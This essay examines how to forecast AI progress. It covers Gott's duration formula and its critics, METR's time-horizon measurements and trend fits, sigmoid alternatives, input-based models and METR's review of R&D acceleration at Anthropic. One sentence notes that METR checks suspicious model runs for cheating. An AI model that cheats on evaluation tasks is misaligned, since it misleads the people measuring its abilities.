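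Astral Codex Ten suggests dating a trend from the last time it changed shape. This is sensible, but it requires a judgement about the data. METR's time horizons have doubled faster for models from 2023 onward than over the whole record. If that was a real change of pace, the present trend is only three years old and has a 40% chance of ending within two years. If it was noise, the trend goes back at least to 2019, the year of the earliest model METR measured, and perhaps further.

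The start date can also depend on the question. A company betting specifically on reasoning models should care about the trend that began in 2024, while someone asking whether neural networks will keep improving at all can start in 2012. In either case, forecasters should choose the date before doing the arithmetic, because otherwise they can easily pick one that confirms what they already believed.

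### Whether a trend has a lifespan

Gott's method works most naturally for things like plays, which have a clear closing date. A trend ends when its pace changes by more than some threshold, which the forecaster has to choose. If time horizons go from doubling every four months to doubling every five, forecasters could disagree about whether the trend has ended.

The 22% chance covers speed-ups as well as slowdowns, since both change the trend's shape. If the two were equally likely, there would be an 11% chance that the first change is a slowdown within two years. The formula also doesn't predict the new pace, which might be slightly slower progress or none at all.

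In *Against the Copernicans*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) found a further problem with applying the formula to things that overlap. Suppose one play has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. The formula gives the older play a 91% chance of still running in 10 weeks' time and the newer one a 50% chance. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the formula gives a 50% chance that both will still be running. This can only be right if the older play is certain to be running whenever the newer one is, which is absurd for two unrelated plays. If the two runs are independent, the chance is about 45%.

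Some readers replied that the formula fits each play separately but not the combination. This defence works, but it requires the user to know already which things have lifespans of their own. AI progress may well be such a combination, made up of growing spending, better chips and better training methods, each of which could stop independently.

### Caves's criticism and the defence of Gott

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that Gott's reasoning holds only for people who don't know how old the thing is. A tourist who comes across the Berlin Wall and has no idea when it went up can reasonably think that every point in its life is equally likely. This tourist can't make a forecast, though, because the formula needs the age. Once a guide mentions that the wall is eight years old, the tourist should rule out every lifespan shorter than eight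 years and keep the other possibilities in the same proportions as before. If S(x) is the chance they would have given beforehand to the wall lasting more than x years, then

chance of at least t more years = S(T + t)/S(T).

This equals Gott's T/(T + t) if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that lasting twice as long is half as likely on any timescale, and few things are like that. In an example from Caves, Gott's formula gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The formula goes wrong because it leaves out what we know about how long people live.

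In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend the core of Gott's argument with an imaginary park full of geysers. You know nothing about geysers, but a sign beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. If one sign shows ten minutes and another ten years, you would expect the second geyser to go on for longer, and you would be amazed to see it stop just as you arrived. They agree that Gott's exact formula is wrong for marriages and human lives, where people know a lot about typical durations. But they think age is often still informative in such cases, since a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married a few weeks ago.

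Monton and Roush (2001) called Gott's argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, but by 2005 Monton had come to think it was mostly right.

The two sides also disagree about where the starting probabilities should come from. Caves argues that long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress at any given moment, and that this exactly cancels the evidence a thing's age would otherwise provide about how long it will last. Monton and Kierland reply that people may already be considering only things now in progress when they set their starting probabilities. For AI, this dispute matters less than the two sides' agreement that the formula is reasonable for someone who can't identify any typical timescale and should give way to better information when there is some.

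We have some information of this kind about AI. Data centres take time to build, companies have limited budgets, and particular methods eventually stop producing gains. Alexander's example of the airspeed record spans three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit. So AI is not like the geysers, and 22% is at best a first guess.

The philosopher Elliott Sober more simply advised people who lack data to collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that someone may need a forecast in the meantime, or may be unable to get the data. Sober's advice and their reply both apply to AI, because researchers can study chips and budgets, but nobody can yet observe how long this kind of progress lasts.

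### How well the formula has done

Gott (2007) reports several tests of the formula in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. Of the 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day the *Nature* paper came out in 1993, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the 95% range. Gott could also settle the cases of 312 of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, by assuming that nobody would stay in office past age 100. The formula was right about 295 of the 312, or 94.55%.

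That is excellent calibration, but the ranges are very wide. In 1993, when Britain's Conservative government had been in power for 14 years, three mathematicians applied the formula to it and got a range of 4.3 months to 546 years. The party lost power less than four years later, which was within the range, but as Caves points out, anyone could have written down a range that wide and been right. The formula gives the same range for an AI trend that began in 2012.

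A harder test is whether things reach twice their present age half the time. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in one university department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were more than ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and Gott would get $2,000 if it didn't. By the formula, these were excellent bets for Gott, but he declined them. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reported that all six dogs had died early enough that he would have won every bet. If each dog had a 50% chance of reaching twice its age, as the formula implies, that would happen only once in 64 times.

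Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest six, because they were picked for their age. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it weakens the case for applying it to AI, because nobody chose the AI trend at random.

### Why people are looking at this trend

People pay attention to AI because it has improved quickly for years, and they rarely notice trends that stopped early. This can mislead forecasters. If 100 technologies are all improving steadily, and each has a 30% chance every year of losing its pace, about eight will still be on trend after seven years. Someone who looks only at one of those eight and applies Gott's formula will give it a 78% chance of two more years. The true chance is 49%, as it was at the start. The estimate is too high because it ignores the 92 technologies that stopped, which show how risky such trends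 are.

Attention can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Gott warns against using the formula at a wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland explain why using the example of a tour bus that takes visitors to see a geyser start erupting. When the bus leaves a few minutes later, the visitors have learned nothing about whether the eruption will be short, because they would have seen those first few minutes whether it was short or long. Similarly, people began asking how long the trend in reasoning models would last because it was new, so its short history is not much evidence that it will end soon. The 50% chance in the table above is therefore probably too high.

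### What changes when something is known about the end

Ord shows that the formula doesn't require the trend to be observed at a random moment. If a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, each year it survives is evidence against the higher values. The observer therefore expects it to last longer and longer, even though its actual chance of ending hasn't changed. Laplace's rule of succession applies the same reasoning in yearly steps. After a trend has lasted seven years, the rule gives an 80% chance of two more, almost the same as Gott's 78%.

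This version makes it easier to add information. A forecaster may believe that wars, recessions or regulation always pose at least a 5% yearly risk of ending the trend, or that the risk grows as the easy improvements run out. They may also know of a physical limit, or of enough data centres under construction to keep progress going for a while. The table shows the result in each case for a seven-year-old trend.

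| What the forecaster knows | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 5 more years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trend's age | 22% | 58% | 7 years |
| The yearly risk is at least 5% | 30% | 45% | 4.3 years |
| The yearly risk grows in proportion to the trend's age | 40% | 34% | 2.9 years |
| The trend can't last more than 10 more years | 38% | 29% | 2.9 years |
| The trend will last at least 2 more years | 0% | 75% | 11 years |

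Assuming that a trend always has at least a small yearly risk of ending changes forecasts for the near future only slightly, but it greatly changes forecasts for the distant future. If that risk is at least 5% a year, the top of the 95% range falls from 273 years to about 37.

If the risk grows exponentially, Lindy's law no longer holds. Ord suggests this is why it fails for people, whose yearly risk of death climbs exponentially in later life. AI progress could be similar, since it has depended on spending that multiplies every few years, and each multiplication is harder to pay for than the last. In that case, an older trend would be closer to its end. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who study the industry in detail think companies can keep up the current rate of scaling for a few more years, which is a reason to lean towards the last row of the table for now.

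### How confident a forecaster can be

Under the formula, the trend is more likely than not to last another year whichever start date a forecaster chooses. The chance is 93% if the trend began in 2012, 88% if it began in 2019 and 67% if it began in 2024. The chances of it lasting ten more years are 58%, 41% and 17%, so whether it is more likely to last that long or end sooner depends on the start date.

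The formula gives no warning that a trend is about to end. A commenter on Weatherson's post pointed out that someone applying it to the Berlin Wall every month would have expected a longer future each time, right up to the month the wall fell. For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of an end in the coming month is 1 in 85, and it shrinks the longer the trend lasts. Forecasters can detect a slowdown only by watching the measurements.

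In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends a very broad probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, rather than short or long timelines. Lindy's law supports a similar attitude to the trend. Someone who is 95% sure that the present pace will last four more years is far more confident than the formula, which gives 64% for a trend that began in 2019. To justify that confidence, they need evidence that is about 11 times as likely if the pace will last that long as if it won't. Someone who is 90% sure that the pace will change within two years needs evidence that is about 32 times as likely if it will change in that time as if it won't.

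## How a capability trend is fitted and extended

Lindy's law gives odds on how long a trend will last, but a forecaster still has to measure the trend's pace. For AI, most people take that pace from METR's chart of time horizons. Much of the chart's uncertainty comes from the curves METR fits to each model's results, though people mostly argue about the straight line through the chart.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

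METR times people who have about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. An AI model gets six attempts at every task, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

The curve that METR fits to the model's results is logistic:

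p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 1/2, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. This curve gives the model an 88% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 33% for a 16-hour task. Extended to 99% success, it gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

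A model's 50% chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method is weakest for long tasks. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, including 31 that took humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. When a model solves most of the long tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a task length near or beyond that of the longest tasks in the set. The horizon is then partly an extrapolation itself, which helps explain why METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

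### From time horizons to a doubling time

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons by release date and gets the doubling time from the line's slope. When METR published the method in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By extending the line, METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. A month of work is about 167 hours, and reaching that from the one-hour horizon of early 2025 takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years.

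In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, and switched to different testing software. It re-estimated 14 models and kept the old figures for the earliest ones. The doubling time over the whole record hardly changed, but recent progress looked faster.

| Models included | Old tasks: doubling time (error range) | New tasks: doubling time (error range) | Growth per year on the new tasks |
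|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks was enough to cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

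*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is tenfold growth in a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This doubling is faster than January's figure for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024, so it doesn't show on its own that progress sped up during 2026.

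Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Extending it at three of METR's published paces shows how much the differences between those paces matter. The first projection, to the end of 2026, covers 13 months.

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 59 hours | 195 hours, or five working weeks |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 41 hours | 281 hours | 1,950 hours, or one working year |
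| 3.6 months | 61 hours | 616 hours | 6,200 hours, or three working years |

The extrapolation therefore depends on which years the forecaster fits. Month-long tasks come within reach in late 2028 at the slowest pace and in about May 2027 at the fastest.

The error ranges widen the forecasts further. For the 131-day pace, the range of 107 to 161 days gives 27 to 65 hours at the end of 2026 and about 640 to 7,400 hours at the end of 2028. An error in the pace compounds with every doubling. An error in the starting point matters less because it shifts every date by the same amount. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks is 170 to 729 minutes, around a central estimate of 320. If 729 minutes were correct, every date on the 131-day line would come about five months sooner.

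### Choosing which years to fit

A long window averages out noise, but it includes years when companies trained their models differently. A short window is more current and much less precise. The standard error of a fitted slope is roughly

s / (√n × spread of the dates),

where s is the typical scatter around the line and n is the number of models. If models come out at a steady rate, halving the window halves both n and the spread, which makes the error about 2.8 times as large.

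A single year can look fast or slow partly by chance. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the whole record. These figures could reflect a steady acceleration, or a constant pace with some lucky recent releases.

A forecaster needs a reason to start a trend line at a particular date. One reason to start in 2024 is that companies released the first reasoning models that year, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration at about the same time in several measures of AI progress. But those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use the results to train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks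 that are harder to check. Starting the line in 2024 is therefore reasonable for forecasting progress on checkable tasks, but riskier for forecasting AI progress in general.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the pace at which they grow. If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and on a logarithmic chart the whole line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reworking the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace could also be biased if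 METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

A more serious problem for the straight line is that a task's difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. METR's logistic curve assumes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the time by ten. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

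On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. The models released between them crossed most of the easy stretch, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect how METR converts difficulty into minutes. The continued doubling after early 2025 is harder to explain this way, because the leading models had moved past the easy stretch by then.

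### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

All of these lines assume that growth is exponential and differ only in its pace. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned the assumption itself. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

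Here d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the other two constants set how steep the curve is and when its growth starts to slow. A sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. METR had argued that any inflection was far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' curve had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

Their sigmoid also fitted much better by mean squared error, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so taking square roots gives typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

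The comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid also has an advantage because it has three adjustable constants, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

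The choice of error measure matters because horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve gives 150 minutes for a model that METR measured at 173 minutes, and three minutes for a model that METR measured at three seconds. The first error is larger in minutes, but the second estimate is too high by a factor of 60.

| Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
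|---|---|---|---|
| 173 minutes | 150 minutes | 529 | 0.02 |
| 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 9 | 17 |

The 13% miss on the recent model is much larger than the sixtyfold miss on the old one when measured in minutes, but much smaller when measured in logarithms. The early years can therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted in minutes. For example, a sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025 and a ceiling of about three and a half hours comes close to METR's 2025 measurements, but it puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at well under half a minute. The measured horizon was over five minutes on the tasks METR was using then. The curve is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but that error counts as only about five minutes in the fit.

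Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty grows in proportion to its estimates, from a few minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Measuring errors in minutes treats both estimates as equally precise and so gives the most weight to the least certain ones. There is some reason to favour recent models, since they have more bearing on next year's progress than GPT-2 does. A forecaster who wants to do so can fit the trend to a shorter period and keep the logarithms.

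### Why early data cannot show where a curve will end

Even with the right kind of error, the data can't rule out a sigmoid. When x is very negative, 1 + eˣ is almost exactly 1, so σ(x) is almost exactly eˣ, an exponential. The ratio between them is

σ(x)/eˣ = 1/(1 + eˣ) = 1 − σ(x).

A sigmoid falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has already reached. If the true horizon is now five hours, the sigmoid is 1% below the exponential with a 500-hour ceiling and 10% below with a 50-hour ceiling. METR's error range for a five-hour model runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so no measurement of that model could distinguish a 50-hour ceiling from a 500-hour ceiling or from no ceiling. Even at the inflection point, where the sigmoid has reached half its ceiling, it is behind the exponential by only a factor of two.

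Data from many models constrain the curve better than data from one, but a ceiling well above the current level is still hard to estimate. METR gives this as a reason for not using logistic trends, since small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

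Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't settle the matter, and so they also propose a mechanism. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added by later training:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The fit uses separate sigmoids for the base technology and reasoning, with the reasoning term set to zero for models without reasoning training. It places the base technology's inflection in November 2024 and projects reasoning's for June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began improving rapidly just as gains from the base technology were slowing.

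They also prove a more general result about a product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, whose inflections are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection and levels off after the last. Between them, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their inflection. With three technologies, the rate goes from three units to two, to one, and then to almost nothing. If a new technology arrives each time an old one matures, the rate stays the same and the trend looks like a single smooth exponential. Whether AI progress continues then depends on whether there will be another advance as large as reasoning, a question they leave to experts in the field.

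### How later models compared

The simple sigmoid failed quickly. When the paper came out in February 2026, METR had already published an estimate above the curve's ceiling, a December figure of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks the paper used. The error range for that model started at 110 minutes, so it could still have been below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more clearly above it. Its estimate was 12 hours, about twice that of GPT-5.2, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and even the bottom of its range was above five hours.

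The two-part model was harder to test at first because it stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July 2026 and levelled off only after that. By November, public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 gives only about ten hours by then, so public models had exceeded both the plotted exponential and the two-part model's curve. The 27-hour figure comes from different and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but progress had not levelled off.

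Data from OpenAI suggest that the two-part model described the past better than the future. The company published a measure of how well its base models predict text before any further training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on this measure, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other later training. This is what Ge and colleagues had proposed. But the base models, which had seemed to reach their limit, began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

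None of this refutes the paper's main argument. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that curves that fit the same few points can predict very different futures, as the failure of their own curve within months also shows.

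### Forecasting from inputs

Instead of extending a curve, forecasters can predict capability from the inputs that drive it. AI companies improve their models by using more computing power, better data and better algorithms, and the algorithms depend on research labour and on computing power for experiments. An input-based forecast estimates how fast each of these will grow and how much each increase will improve capability.

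A simple version combines computing power and algorithms into "effective compute". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year companies use four times as much computing power and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that horizons double twice a year and that every tenfold increase in effective compute produces the same number of doublings. If budgets tighten and computing power only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year. Horizons then double about 1.4 times a year, so the doubling time rises from six months to a little over eight.

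Extrapolation alone can't produce a result like that, because past horizons contain no information about next year's budgets. An input-based forecast can also predict a slowdown before it appears on the chart. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* bases its prediction of a slowdown on the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. If a company uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share reaches half, moving resources can at most double it, and any further growth requires more total computing power.

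These forecasts still involve extrapolation, because the inputs must be forecast too, usually by extending their trends. The number of doublings that each tenfold increase produces comes from the same short record as METR's line, and nobody can predict when the next idea as productive as reasoning will arrive. The method's great advantage is that each assumption is visible, so people can disagree about a budget or a growth rate instead of the shape of a curve.

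When AI does some of the research, research labour is no longer a separate input, because better AI supplies more of it, which helps produce still better AI. The AI Futures Project's model includes this loop, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simpler version by a METR researcher. Whether the loop is already speeding up progress became a practical question in autumn 2026.

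### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It had access to staff, unreleased models, internal test scores and data on computing power. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

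METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still led the work, and AI mainly assisted them. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain in individual productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

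Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. METR was unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

Infobae notes that METR thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR also thought the index might exaggerate real gains, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding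 doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's, because companies also spend on experiments, staff and running AI agents, none of which counts as training compute.

The trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raised Anthropic's own earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

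OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. These doubling times are close to METR's two more recent figures for the 50% horizon. OpenAI's evidence therefore supports a fast trend but not a doubling of its pace.

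### Extending the level, the rate or the acceleration

If progress has sped up, a forecaster has to decide whether to assume that the level, the rate or the acceleration will continue. If the level continues, models stay as good as they are now. If the rate continues, horizons keep doubling at the latest pace, and if the acceleration continues, the doublings keep getting faster. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In its last row, the pace doubles each year, as METR found at Anthropic.

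| What continues | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| The rate | 270 hours | 2,700 hours, or 1.4 working years |
| The acceleration | 760 hours | 590,000 hours, or about 300 working years |

The last row assumes that the pace rises smoothly. If the pace starts at r doublings a year, it reaches r × 2ᵗ a year after t years, and the total over T years is r(2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2 doublings. With r at 3.3, that is 4.8 doublings in the first year and 14.4 over the first two years. This is not a serious estimate, because it applies one company's acceleration on an index to a different measure for the whole field, but it shows how sensitive such forecasts are. The AI 2027 timelines model also allowed successive doublings to get faster.

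The data support the rate of progress better than they support its acceleration. Estimating a rate requires two well-measured horizons some distance apart, while estimating how the rate is changing requires at least two well-measured rates, and the periods here are already short. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes one change between two periods. That change could also have occurred because Anthropic caught up with its rivals or because the earlier period was unusually slow. In either case, the sensible forecast would be that progress continues at the new rate without accelerating further.

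Progress can keep accelerating only if something keeps driving the acceleration, and the best candidate is AI's growing role in research. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the review and it was not confident in the result. These are reasons to give some weight to the last row. But someone who predicts continued acceleration on these grounds needs evidence for what is driving it, just as someone who predicts a slowdown needs evidence for its cause.

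## Whether extrapolating by default favours one hypothesis unfairly

METR's measurements are compatible with progress that continues at the same pace, speeds up or is about to slow. A forecaster who assumes a steady pace by default has chosen one of many possible futures, and critics think that choice needs more justification than it usually gets.

### One suspect in a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, called this kind of mistake "privileging the hypothesis". Yudkowsky and Nesov, in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, define it as singling out a possibility for attention without enough evidence to justify it. In their example, police investigating a murder in a town of a million people have almost no clues. A detective proposes that they consider one resident, Mortimer Snodgrass, though anyone in town might be guilty.

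Most of the evidence in such a case is needed to find a suspect worth discussing, and a detective who begins by asking whether anyone can rule Mortimer out has skipped that step. If all million residents are equally likely to be guilty at first, the odds against Mortimer are 999,999 to 1. Narrowing the list to ten equally likely people, including Mortimer, brings the odds down to 9 to 1. That takes evidence about 111,000 times as likely if he is guilty as if he isn't. Getting from there to even odds takes a factor of only 9.

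Someone who makes steady doubling the default may be favouring one hypothesis unfairly. If they name one curve and keep it because sceptics can't disprove it, the curve has passed a test that many other curves would also pass.

The comparison is a little unfair to extrapolation. Nothing connected Mortimer to the murder, whereas a steady doubling time roughly fits years of measurements. Most imaginable curves don't fit them, including every curve on which horizons stayed flat after 2019. So the forecaster has already ruled out some of the alternatives, and the question is how many are left.

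It also matters whether the forecaster wants readers to consider a scenario or to believe it. The scenario *AI 2027* follows a single path in great detail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer stories are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. That is a good reason to study a scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario more probable.

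### Goodman's riddle applied to trends

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1983) showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that many patterns can fit the same evidence. He pointed out to a lecture audience that every word they had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence. This pattern had no exceptions, yet nobody expected it to hold for every word still to come.

Goodman concluded that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His best-known example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined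 after the date.

A trend in AI has the same problem. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months. One hypothesis is that they will keep doing so. Another is that they will do so until the end of 2026 and then double every twelve months. Every measurement to date fits both hypotheses. But if the horizon is 27 hours at the end of 2026, the first predicts 216 hours a year later and the second predicts 54. Changing the date or the later doubling time gives any number of other hypotheses.

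The slower curve can't be rejected just because it mentions a date, since whether a hypothesis needs a date depends on the language used to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why. Speakers of a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", which swaps green and blue, would need a date to define "green". Redrawing a chart can have the same effect. If every month after 2026 is drawn a third as wide, the slowdown becomes a straight line and steady doubling becomes a line with a kink.

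Forecasters have serious reasons to disagree about what to put on the horizontal axis. METR plots time horizons against the date. The AI Futures Project relates them to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown at a fairly steady rate, so a trend that is straight on one chart has also been straight on the other. If that growth slows, a straight trend on one chart will be curved on the other.

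METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, 2-fold in 2030 and only 1.25-fold a year by 2058. If horizons depended on computing power alone and doubled every four months today, their doubling time would be about 5.5 months in 2030 and 17 months by 2058. A forecaster could therefore extend a straight line relating horizons to computing power and still predict a slowdown.

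A hypothesis isn't bad just because it mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of cosmologists' good hypotheses about the first 30 milliseconds after the big bang. A forecast that progress will slow in 2027 is just as good if someone can say what will slow it that year, such as companies running out of computing power to shift to reinforcement learning.

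### Why no forecast is neutral

Forecasters who reject the trend still need another forecast. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, "no change" predicts 27 hours a year later, while a return to the average pace since 2019, which was 3.6-fold growth a year, predicts about 98 hours. "A slowdown" predicts no number until someone specifies when it will come and how large it will be, and then it is one more curve that fits the past. A sceptic who is sure that progress will stop next year has also singled out one of several hypotheses that fit the past.

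Declining to forecast still favours one hypothesis, as AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues with the example of deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot now and pays off over a career, so it is a worse choice if AI is about to do most legal work. Someone who ignores AI because it is too speculative is acting as if it were far away, and avoiding all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain means acting as if AI might be close.

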